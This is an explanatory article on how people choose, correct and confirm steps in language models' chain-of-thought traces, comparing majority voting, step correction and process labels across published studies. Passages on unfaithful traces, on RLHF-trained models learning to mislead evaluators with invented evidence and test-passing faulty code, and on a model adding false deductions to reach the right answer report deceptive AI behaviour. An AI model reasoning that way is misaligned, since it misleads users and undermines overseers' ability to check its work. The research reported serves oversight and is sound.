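# Human feedback on chain-of-thought reasoning: choosing, correcting and confirming a model's steps

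## What is a reasoning trace, and where can a person step in?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. Language models are programs that have learned to continue text by training on very large amounts of it. They solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out the steps first, and many current models do so by default. A person can step in by picking the best of several traces, correcting a faulty line, approving lines one at a time, or marking lines as right or wrong for developers to use in training a model. Human feedback on chain-of-thought reasoning covers all of these practices, which differ considerably in how much work they take and which errors they fix.

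Suppose a model has to work out how much a woman earns if she has 16 eggs, eats 3 and sells the rest at $2 each. A sound trace takes two steps: she has 16 − 3 = 13 eggs to sell, so she earns 13 × 2 = 26 dollars. A faulty trace might start with 16 × 2 = 32, as if she sold every egg, then subtract the 3 eggs she ate to get 32 − 3 = 29 and give $29 as the answer.

Each of these traces has two steps if a step is one calculation. Other researchers may count a sentence, a line or a paragraph as a step, which makes step counts from different studies hard to compare. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study of mathematical reasoning by the AI company OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start a new line for every step, so that the boundaries were clear.

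### How an error carries forward

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each new token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. It then selects one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. For a question q and a trace of n tokens, the probability of the whole trace is

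P(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on all the tokens before it, and the procedure never changes a token once it is in the text. In the faulty egg trace, 32 appears in the first step, so the model computes the second step from a text that contains 32. The second step, 32 − 3 = 29, is correct arithmetic, but it subtracts eggs from dollars. The model would have been very unlikely to write that subtraction if the text had started with 13 eggs.

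Lightman and colleagues observe that one logical error can derail a much longer solution. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) experimented with problems from entrance-exam to university level. They found that flawed traces usually had a correct opening, a middle with clear errors, and a final stretch where the strategy might still be plausible but the earlier mistakes had contaminated the content. A reviewer who starts from the end of such a trace may find sensible-looking reasoning applied to wrong numbers.

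Length makes this worse. If every step had an independent 99% chance of being right, a trace of 10 steps would be free of errors about 90% of the time, and a trace of 100 steps only about 37%. Real steps are not independent, and this calculation probably understates how often final answers are right, because a model can correct a mistake later in the trace. After writing 16 × 2 = 32, for example, it could subtract the value of the eaten eggs, 3 × 2 = 6, and still arrive at 26. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for its Claude models, describes reasoning in which Claude checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. It is less clear how reliable such self-correction is. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models corrected themselves reliably only when the errors were easy to detect, but the models of late 2026 are far stronger than the ones in those studies.

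### Four qualities that are easy to confuse

People who call a trace "good" may mean that its final answer is correct, that its steps are correct, that they can read it, or that it shows how the model reached the answer. A trace can have any one of these qualities and lack another.

The 29-dollar trace ends in a wrong answer, so anyone who knows the answer is 26 can reject it without reading the steps. A trace that reaches the right answer through wrong steps is harder to catch. For example, a trace might contain the steps 16 − 3 = 12 and 12 × 2 = 26. Both are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. According to Lightman and colleagues, models trained only on final answers regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues observed the same problem in their own tests.

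A trace is readable if a person can follow it. The 29-dollar trace is readable, which is part of the danger. A model might also reach 26 through sound reasoning written as a page of abbreviations and abandoned attempts, which no reviewer could check in a reasonable time.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the model's answer. A model may have met a very similar egg problem in its training text, with the answer 26 attached. It could then produce 26 from memory and write two correct steps that played no part in reaching it. The steps would be easy to read, but the trace would misrepresent where the answer came from. Even a careful reading of the trace would not reveal this, so one way to test for it is to change the problem. With 18 eggs the answer should be 30, and a model that still ends on 26 was not calculating. Zhou and colleagues report cases in which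 a model repeated an answer although they had changed the input values.

### Judging the answer and judging the steps

In outcome feedback, a person judges only the final answer, and in process feedback, they judge each step. For the 29-dollar trace, outcome feedback is just "wrong", while process feedback also shows that the trouble starts at step 1. The two kinds of feedback disagree on the trace whose errors cancel out, because the final answer is right but both steps are wrong.

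Lightman and colleagues compare outcome and process feedback by how much information each provides. They argue that for a fully correct solution, both convey that every step is right. For an incorrect solution, both reveal that a mistake exists, but process feedback also shows where it is. The claim about correct solutions assumes that whoever gives the outcome feedback can tell a correct solution from one that reaches the right answer by luck. As the researchers point out, an automatic check of the final answer cannot do this.

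Outcome feedback is much cheaper where an answer key exists. A program could check the answers to the mathematics problems in the OpenAI study, but the researchers saw no simple way to automate the judgement of steps, so they hired people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous steps, including those that are technically valid but a poor idea. In the egg problem, the bare equation 16 × 2 = 32 is true, and it is a usable start for someone who means to subtract 6 dollars afterwards. A labeller who reads it as the value of all the eggs might mark it neutral. But the faulty trace uses it as a statement of what the woman earns from her sales, which is false.

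The researchers used labels only up to the first incorrect step because further labels would have given process feedback an even larger information advantage, making the comparison harder to interpret. Stopping there also kept the labour similar for both kinds of feedback, since without an answer key a person can only show that a solution is wrong by finding a mistake in it.

Feedback also differs in whether it changes one answer or the model itself. A user who points out that the woman sells only 13 eggs may get a corrected answer, but this doesn't change the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The next user with the same problem may get 29 again. Developers can change parameters by collecting many judgements and using them for training. For instance, they may build a process reward model, which predicts whether each step of a new trace is correct. One person's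 label then has a small effect on many later traces, but almost none on the trace that person labelled.

### Where a person can step in

A person can wait to step in until the model has produced several complete attempts. Models usually select tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose that of five traces for the egg problem, three end in 26 and two in 29. A majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency, picks 26 without human involvement. A person could instead read all five and choose one, without having to explain what went wrong in the others. Choosing is useless, though, if all five end in 29.

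When there is only one finished trace, a person can correct it through dialogue or by editing the trace. In dialogue correction, the user sends a follow-up message, for example pointing out that the 3 eaten eggs bring in no money. The faulty solution stays in the conversation and is part of the model's input for the new attempt. Zhou and colleagues describe it as common for the model to write that the step was wrong and then repeat the mistake at the same step. In trace editing, the user changes the text itself, replacing 16 × 2 = 32 with 16 − 3 = 13 and deleting the line after it, and has the model answer again from the edited version. This can fail too. In preliminary experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that if the edited trace was too close to the original, the model could regenerate the old, wrong continuation.

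Stepwise confirmation lets a person intervene earlier. The model pauses after each step, so the person can reject 16 × 2 = 32 before the model goes on to write 29. Zhou and colleagues consider this ideal, but they note that current model architectures do not natively support it. A developer has to imitate it by chaining a separate request for each step.

When labelling steps for training, a person marks step 1 of the 29-dollar trace as negative and moves on to the next solution without correcting the step, so any benefit comes after training.

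### What providers let users see and change

All of these methods except the crudest kind of choosing need a trace that a person can read. In late 2026, whether one is available depends on the provider. As of November, Anthropic's guide lists no setting that returns Claude's raw trace through the API, the interface developers' programs use to call a model. Developers can request a summary written by a different model. On Claude 5 and later models, the thinking text comes back empty unless they ask for it. On several of these models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, requests to include the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused.

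OpenAI's policy is much the same. According to its guide *Reasoning models*, which in June 2026 was built around GPT-5.5, OpenAI does not show the raw reasoning but provides a summary on request. With that model, ChatGPT users could see what OpenAI called a "Thinking trace", which was presumably also a summary. As of September, Google also returns only summaries for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and it recommends reading them to find out why a response went wrong. Google Cloud's guide *Thinking* says that Agent Studio users can see "the full thinking process", but later describes what they see as summaries.

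Raw text is easier to get from Chinese providers and from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. As of August 2026, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the chain of thought of its V4 models in a field beside the answer. Moonshot AI does something similar with its Kimi K3 models. OpenAI treats its open-weight models differently from its hosted ones. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, it asks developers who serve the gpt-oss models through their own chat API to include the raw trace in the response unless the request excludes it.

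The difference matters to anyone checking steps, because a summary is another model's account of the trace. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, which may well be true, but condensing can leave out an error as small as taking 3 from 32.

Some products let users redirect a model while it is still reasoning. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes this feature for developers using GPT-6 models; it is not available for GPT-5.6 or earlier. The system queues the user's message, finishes the item it is working on, and then starts a new response that takes the message into account. It does not rewrite output already sent, so a user could add "she eats 3 of them first" mid-response but could not strike out 16 × 2 = 32. ChatGPT had a version of this earlier. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reported an "Update" button for GPT-5 Pro, and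 in June 2026 OpenAI's help pages still said users could add instructions while GPT-5.5 was thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from November, does not mention the feature, so its status in the current app is less certain. GitHub offers steering in the command-line version of its coding assistant, Copilot, where users can also give a reason when they refuse the assistant permission to use a tool.

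Editing the hidden trace is mostly impossible with hosted models. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before returning it, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API returns an error if a developer has altered the messages, tools or instructions that came before a block of reasoning. On four other recent models, the rule applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Developers can avoid the error by having the affected reasoning removed, and the model then continues without it. The rule is meant to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output, because edits to earlier turns could make Claude print its reasoning, but it also applies to edits meant as honest corrections.

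Visible reasoning is not always editable either. In a conversation without tools, DeepSeek drops the reasoning from earlier turns and ignores it if a user sends it back. Someone who spots 16 × 2 = 32 in the trace has to quote it in the next message, because editing the trace has no effect.

An ordinary user of a hosted model can still ask the same question several times and choose among the answers, or object in a follow-up message. The user can also ask for a worked solution, correct it, and paste it into a new question, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues do. Asking for one step at a time is a rough form of stepwise confirmation. If the model reasons in a hidden trace first, however, the worked solution is a separate text written after that trace, and the model may have settled on 29 before writing its first visible line.

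## Does it help to have people choose among several candidate answers?

Choosing helps if at least one candidate is right and the person can tell which one. Suppose a model answers the same question five times, and each candidate is right with probability 0.4, independently of the others. At least one is right with probability 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92. A person who recognises a right answer 80% of the time when there is one succeeds in 0.92 × 0.8 = 74% of cases, against 40% for someone who takes the first candidate. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one is right rises to 0.99, but the person's success rate rises only to 80%. Beyond five or so, the person's judgement is the limit, and a longer list probably makes judging harder.

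### When the candidates share a mistake

Assuming that the candidates are independent is optimistic, because they come from one model reading one question, and a model that misreads the question once will tend to misread it again. Suppose the model always fails on half of all questions, and on the other half each candidate is right with probability 0.8. The average accuracy per candidate is still 0.4, but five candidates now contain a right answer only 50% of the time. The same person then succeeds in 40% of cases, so reading five traces is no better than taking the first.

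Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If five wrong answers are 29, 29, 29, 32 and 48, three of the ten possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.3. Althoubi ran two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, leaving the parameters unchanged. On 500 competition mathematics problems, the probability for the smaller model was 0.38 with reasoning off and 0.51 with it on. It was higher with reasoning on in all ten such comparisons. A reasoning model is wrong less often, but its wrong candidate answers are more likely to match.

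### Majority vote

A majority vote needs neither a person nor an answer key, and it can work even if most candidates are wrong. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a model is right 30% of the time, and the vote still finds the correct answer if the wrong ones are scattered over many values. Whether a person does better than the vote depends on how the errors are distributed. The figures below are for five candidates that are right 40% of the time on average, with ties in the vote broken at random.

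| Situation | Set contains a right answer | Person who recognises it 80% of the time | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent candidates, wrong answers all different | 92% | 74% | 71% |
| Independent candidates, wrong answers all the same | 92% | 74% | 32% |
| Half the questions hopeless, candidates 80% right on the rest | 50% | 40% | 47–50% |

The person has a large advantage only when the wrong answers agree and outnumber the right ones. When the errors are scattered, the person has to recognise a right answer about 78% of the time to match the vote. In the last row the person does worse than the vote, because on the answerable questions the right answer is nearly always the most common one, and the person still misses it one time in five. A sensible person would also look at how many times each answer appears, and would do better than 40%.

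According to the *Guide*, an early test of voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Smaller votes gained less. *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023) used a five-candidate vote as a baseline for its Manual Correction System, in which people correct individual steps. With GPT-3, the vote raised accuracy on the same kind of word problems from 56.5% to 58.9%, but lowered it on the algebra set AQuA from 40.6% to 38.2%. This may be because AQuA is multiple-choice, and wrong answers coincide more easily when there are few options.

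Correlated errors also shrink the number of votes that count. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number as

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. On some problems, voting does active harm. If a model produces the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, each extra vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Althoubi reports that in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% and 66% of a set of hard science questions for the two models tested.

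Polling different models doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person choosing among the answers could in principle do better than both the vote and the best model. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the 15 models' answers may have covered most of the plausible options, in which case the person would need to know Colombian law to pick the right one.

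With current reasoning models, a person has fairly little room to improve on the vote. The vote is right whenever most candidates are right, so a person can beat it only on the remaining problems. In Althoubi's tests, those made up 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on, and they included problems where all eight candidates were wrong. Sending a person only the questions on which the candidates disagree would miss some errors, because agreement is weak evidence of a correct answer on hard questions. Althoubi cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

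### How well people pick

The 80% in these calculations is an assumption. The most direct test of it is in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024). For each task, 15 programmers saw five short Python programs, one correct and four buggy ones from GPT-3.5. They could run the code, and they had to say whether any program was correct and which. They succeeded 40% of the time. At that rate, the calculation with independent candidates gives 0.92 × 0.4 = 37%, slightly worse than accepting the first candidate unread.

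The same programmers did much better when one version of the tool, before listing any programs, showed them two example inputs with outputs and asked whether each was what they wanted. The tool then discarded every program that conflicted with their answers, which left three or four to read. Success rose to 84%, with no significant change in the time taken. In another version the programmers had to supply the correct output themselves, and success was 64%, which was not significantly better than choosing unaided. A mistaken reply at this stage removes the correct program from the list.

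People also accept a candidate when they should reject them all. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, gave 17 programmers a task in which all five suggestions were wrong. Three accepted one anyway, including one who relied on a comment in the code that ties would be resolved alphabetically, which the code did not do. None of the eight programmers whose editor displayed the program's intermediate values as it ran made this mistake, but with so few people the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

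Results are better in mathematics. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge single answers to competition problems, without alternatives to compare. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is small, and the students had passed a placement test, so many could probably work out the answers themselves. Still, seeing the reasoning did not help them, which is a concern for methods that rely on people reading five traces to choose an answer.

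### Choosing branches instead of whole answers

A person can also choose before the model has finished any candidate answer. In a tree of thoughts, the model proposes several possible next steps, extends one or more of them, and repeats the process. *iToT* (Boyle, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface in which the user picks the branch to extend or writes a new one. The paper includes three worked cases but no measured trial. In one case, a student wanted to prove that the complement of a disconnected graph is connected. The model ranked a faulty approach first, but the student had already tried it and failed, and so chose the other, correct one. The case shows that a user's knowledge can redirect the model, but not how often users have such knowledge.

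Even in theory, choosing at every step can work less well than choosing among whole traces. If a solution takes two steps, each right with probability 0.63, a whole trace is again right 40% of the time. With five options per step, a correct path is available 99% of the time, but the person has to recognise the right option twice. If they manage this 80% of the time at each step, they reach a correct solution only 63% of the time (0.99 × 0.8 × 0.8), against 74% when choosing among whole traces. Choosing at every step does better only if single steps are easier to judge, with people recognising the right option roughly 86% of the time or more.

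There is some evidence that it can help. *HiLDe* (2025) describes a coding assistant that highlights the important decisions in generated code and offers alternatives for each. In a study, 18 participants produced significantly fewer security vulnerabilities with it than with a conventional assistant. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, tested an editable tree of reasoning with 16 people, who reported more control over the reasoning and more confidence in their final decisions. The tool was meant for personal decisions with no single right answer, so the study could not show whether that confidence was justified.

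### How choices become training data

A choice can outlast the conversation in which someone made it. If a person prefers the $26 trace to the $29 trace, a developer can store the two as a preference pair, and picking one trace out of five yields up to four pairs. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset includes choices among next steps as well. From many pairs, developers train a reward model, which assigns each response a score r. The usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

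P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model can also select the highest-scoring of several candidates without further human input.

Companies collect such judgements on a large scale. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who rate and critique sets of ChatGPT responses to real prompts. According to their instructions, responses should be accurate and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

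A pair records which response people preferred but not why. Suppose they prefer a well-written wrong trace to a terse correct one in 60% of comparisons. The formula then scores the wrong trace higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. Although this margin is small, a program that always keeps the higher-scoring trace will keep the wrong one every time.

People's choices may be less firm than this method requires. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 annotators to pick the better of two chatbot responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and in 91% of these they didn't notice. This suggests that many people had no strong reason for their choice, though it doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong, since ordinary annotation involves no swaps. Wu also trained reward models with some labels deliberately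 reversed. Reversing between one-sixth and one-third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses but barely changed the usual accuracy measure.

### When persuasive traces win

In the best-known test of where this leads, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer and its supporting argument about a long passage. Ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run their own tests. Neither group was told which version of the model had produced an output. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers counted accepted errors only on questions that both versions had got wrong.

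| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, human judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, users' choices between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each task | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks, but their errors changed. Their wrong arguments became more consistent and cited invented evidence that readers found convincing, while their faulty programs became harder to read and passed the tests that the students wrote. The programming result is less direct evidence about human preferences, since its reward was an automatic stand-in for human judgement. All the models were also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and readers had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

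Later work is consistent with this, though none of it repeats the experiment exactly. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Zhu and colleagues used other language models as raters and looked at wrong answers to word problems that the raters had accepted before seeing any reasoning. Once they saw the reasoning, the raters caught 72% of these errors, but only 60% after the answering model's developers had trained it on preference pairs. Trust may add to the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human advisers, more persuasive.

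Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of approval. Those models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. An answer key or a thorough set of tests is therefore a safer training signal than people's choices, when one is available. Otherwise, showing people opposing arguments may help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered its judges' accuracy, while making both sides of a debate more persuasive raised it. Candidate answers offer some of the same contrast when they differ, but not when they all share a mistake, and they don't respond to each other as debaters do.

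## Does correcting one wrong step repair the answer?

Correcting one wrong step can repair the answer when the rest of the trace is sound, as with a single wrong sum, and the model can carry the corrected value through to the end. If the model has misread the question, there is usually no single step to fix, and a person would have to rewrite most of the trace. The mix of these cases varies widely by task. In an early test with GPT-3, Cai and colleagues found that people who checked every trace could repair 88% of the wrong answers on one task and none on another.

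### The Manual Correction System

The system that Cai and colleagues built in 2023 has four stages:

1. GPT-3 answers a question five times.
2. A program compares the five final answers and flags the question for a person if they disagree strongly.
3. For each flagged question, a person reads one of the traces and changes a faulty step, adds a missing one or deletes a superfluous one. A step here is a sentence.
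4. GPT-3 receives the question again with the corrected steps and writes a final answer, always selecting the most likely token.

In the paper's version of the egg problem, the model writes 2 × (16 − 3) = 25, and the person changes 25 to 26. In an example of adding a step, a park has 83 trees, 36 of them willows and the rest oaks. The model works out that there are 47 oaks but then answers that there are 47 more oaks than willows, so the person adds the step 47 − 36 = 11. In an example of deletion, a boy has 5 oranges, gets 3 more and buys 9 Skittles. The person removes a step in which the model subtracts the Skittles from the oranges.

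The first two edits contain the final answer, so GPT-3 only had to copy it. Such cases don't reveal much about whether a model can continue reasoning from a corrected step.

### Deciding which traces to check

The system ranks questions by what Cai and colleagues call diversity entropy, a measure of how much the sampled answers disagree:

DE = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the distinct answers, and p is the share of the samples that ended in each one. If the five answers to the egg problem are 26, 26, 26, 29 and 13, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In natural logarithms the score is

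−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

Five identical answers score 0, and five different ones score ln 5 ≈ 1.61. In the main experiments, people reviewed the 40% of questions with the highest scores.

This worked very well on SingleEq, a set of 508 short word problems. The five samples agreed on 369 questions, and GPT-3's first answer was right on 97.8% of them. It was right on only 51.1% of the other 139. A reviewer who checked only those 139, just over a quarter of the set, would therefore have seen about 68 of the 76 wrong answers.

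Like a majority vote, the score misses mistakes that all five samples share. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the first answer was right only 66.3% of the time when the samples agreed, and more than half of all errors had a score of 0. On the multiple-choice set AQuA, unanimous answers were right 52.1% of the time. The score probably misses a larger share of errors with current models, since Althoubi found that reasoning mode makes wrong answers more alike.

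### What correction gained

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in per cent. The last column comes from a test in the paper's appendix, in which people checked every trace regardless of cost.

| Dataset | Plain chain of thought | Majority vote | Correction of 40% | Correction and vote | Correction of every trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub | 82.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| MultiArith | 93.0 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
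| SingleEq | 85.0 | 89.2 | 92.5 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| SingleOp | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| ASDiv | 73.2 | 77.7 | 75.5 | 79.6 | 75.6 |
| AQuA | 40.6 | 38.2 | 44.1 | 41.3 | 47.6 |
| SVAMP | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 |
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 58.9 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 63.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.3 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 74.6 |
| StrategyQA | 60.1 | 61.4 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Last letters | 49.2 | 54.4 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 93.8 |
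| Coinflip | 81.4 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 93.2 | 81.4 |

On the first eight sets, all arithmetic, Cai and colleagues report that correction improves on plain chain of thought by an average of 4.68 points, or 6.39 points with a majority vote added. The gains in their results table are slightly larger, at 4.83 and 6.96 points. A majority vote without human help gains 3.3 points, so human correction adds about 3.7 of the 6.96 points.

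Correction alone did worse than voting on ASDiv, SVAMP, CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and Coinflip. According to Cai and colleagues, the two methods fix different errors. Voting helps with misunderstandings, because the model may interpret the question correctly in a new sample, but it does little for faulty calculation, where a person's edit is most useful. This is presumably why combining the methods matched or beat both on every dataset except AQuA, where voting lowered accuracy.

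### Errors that one edit cannot fix

Cai and colleagues report that their correctors could not repair misread questions, wrong formulas or traces whose whole structure was wrong. These errors were very common. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, correcting every trace raised accuracy only from 56.5% to 63.8%, so the correctors repaired about one in six wrong answers. They repaired 88% of the wrong answers on the last-letters task, where the model joins the final letters of four words, 87% on AddSub and 60% on SingleEq. On the other nine sets they repaired fewer than half, including 8% on CommonsenseQA and none on Coinflip. Cai and colleagues write that correcting single steps solves the majority of incorrect traces, but by these figures that is true of only three of the twelve sets.

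However, checking 40% of the questions was enough to get much of the possible gain. On GSM8K, it added 5.1 of a possible 7.3 points, even though the samples disagreed on 81% of the questions and many disputed traces went unread.

### Did the correctors know the answers?

Cai and colleagues do not report who made the corrections or whether these people could see the right answers. There are some hints that they could, at least in the appendix test. On SVAMP, correcting every trace produced 95 more right answers, exactly the number of errors the paper classifies as repairable. The two figures also match on AQuA, CommonsenseQA and the last-letters task. If both counts are accurate, no correction turned a right answer into a wrong one in almost 3,000 questions.

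That would be a remarkable record for people without an answer key. In the system's cost comparison, people who solved the SingleEq problems themselves were right only 93.2% of the time. The two sets of numbers could also match because the researchers derived one from the other. If the correctors did know the answers, the table shows how GPT-3 responds to good corrections, and reviewers who had to find the errors themselves would probably produce smaller gains.

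### Knowing only where the error is

A corrector in this system supplies both the location of the error and a better step. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested whether the location alone is enough. They collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise looked for the first mistake in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the traces for the fifth task, matching brackets.

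Language models were much worse at this. GPT-4 did best of the five tested, but it correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, for only 52.9% of the traces.

The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its mistakes were, without explaining what was wrong. Their procedure, called backtracking, removes the faulty step and everything after it. The model regenerates that step with more randomness, trying up to eight times to produce something different, and then continues to the end. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Backtracking from a randomly chosen step corrected 5% to 22%, so some of the benefit comes from trying again, but most of it comes from knowing where the mistake is.

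Backtracking can also spoil a right answer, if the trace reached it in spite of a mistake. On the object-tracking task it repaired 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. For a model that starts with accuracy a, the change is

(1 − a) × 0.439 − a × 0.067

which is positive only if a is below about 87%. As Tyen and colleagues calculate, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, and one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 6.7% represents just 3 traces out of 45, so the break-even point is very rough. Still, current models get most questions of this kind right, and revising every trace that contains a mistake could easily do more harm than good. It makes more sense to revise only those whose answers are probably wrong, which is what the disagreement score is for.

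Tyen and colleagues also simulated reviewers who sometimes point to the wrong step. On most tasks, correction fixed more answers than it spoiled once the reviewers picked the right step about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than this. The human annotators would have easily exceeded it, although the tasks were artificial and the traces mostly short.

### Can newer models find their own errors?

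Reasoning models are better at finding mistakes, but still unreliable. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the search for mistakes in Tyen's traces with several reasoning models. One, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, scored 89% on its best task and 31% on its worst.

A model may fail to find the error even when given a correct solution. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to identify the first wrong step in faulty mathematics solutions. GPT-4o found it 54% of the time on grade-school problems and 39% on harder ones, and a reference solution raised these figures only to 64% and 44%. The ability to solve a problem was barely related to the ability to locate the error.

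One model in this study, a math-trained version of Qwen2.5, did worse on the grade-school problems when it had the reference solution. When Srivatsa and colleagues asked the models to rewrite each faulty solution with the errors fixed, this model often left the first wrong step in place and added false deductions later so that the final answer came out right.

More recent models have been tested on harder material: records of AI agents carrying out long tasks. These records include commands and their results as well as reasoning, so they are only partly comparable. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The best score for finding the first mistake was 27% in software engineering, 32% in computer use and 63% in science tasks, where the runs were much shorter. The models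 were often close. GPT-5.5, for example, was within three steps of the mistake in 49% of the software runs but identified the exact step in only 22%. A near miss may be good enough for a person who then reads the neighbouring steps. It is less useful for automatic backtracking, because cutting the trace too late leaves the mistake in.

### Do repairs still work on newer models?

In the closest recent counterpart to the Manual Correction System, a model replaces the human reviewer. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, collected wrong traces from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GPT-6 Astra located the errors and wrote a minimal replacement for each faulty step, without seeing the correct answers. The researchers discarded 698 replacements that gave away the final answer, a rule that would also have excluded some of the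 examples in Cai's paper. They then cut each trace at the error and had the original model continue, once without help and once from the replacement step.

Replacing the wrong step raised the share of right answers from 5.9% to 9.7% across 2,478 errors. The gain was 14.8 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.6 points on the harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Both models normally solve about 90% of the GPQA questions, so they could often finish the solution after the error was corrected. They solve only 25 to 35% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions, and tended to have further difficulty after the correction. Correcting one step therefore helps most on problems that the model could nearly solve without help.

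The GPQA figure is less reliable than it looks because the 406 errors behind it came from only 20 questions. Another model audited a sample of the errors from both sets and rejected about a fifth of the replacement steps, so better corrections might have helped more.

Li and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a single error to repair in each trace. Repairing the earliest error led to a right answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an error chosen at random. Part of this advantage comes from deleting more of the faulty trace. When the model continued from just before the earliest error without a replacement step, it was right about 10% of the time. Whatever the cause of the advantage, a reviewer with time for one correction would do better to read from the top and fix the first error.

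Correcting a step can also improve the trace while barely changing how often the answer is right. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained small models to solve search puzzles, in which the models often lost track of whether they had already visited a position. Telling the model whether it had visited the position at the first such mistake raised the share of attempts with both a fully valid trace and a working solution from 17% to 45%. But the solution worked in 87 to 88% of attempts with or without this help, because these puzzles usually have more than one route to the goal.

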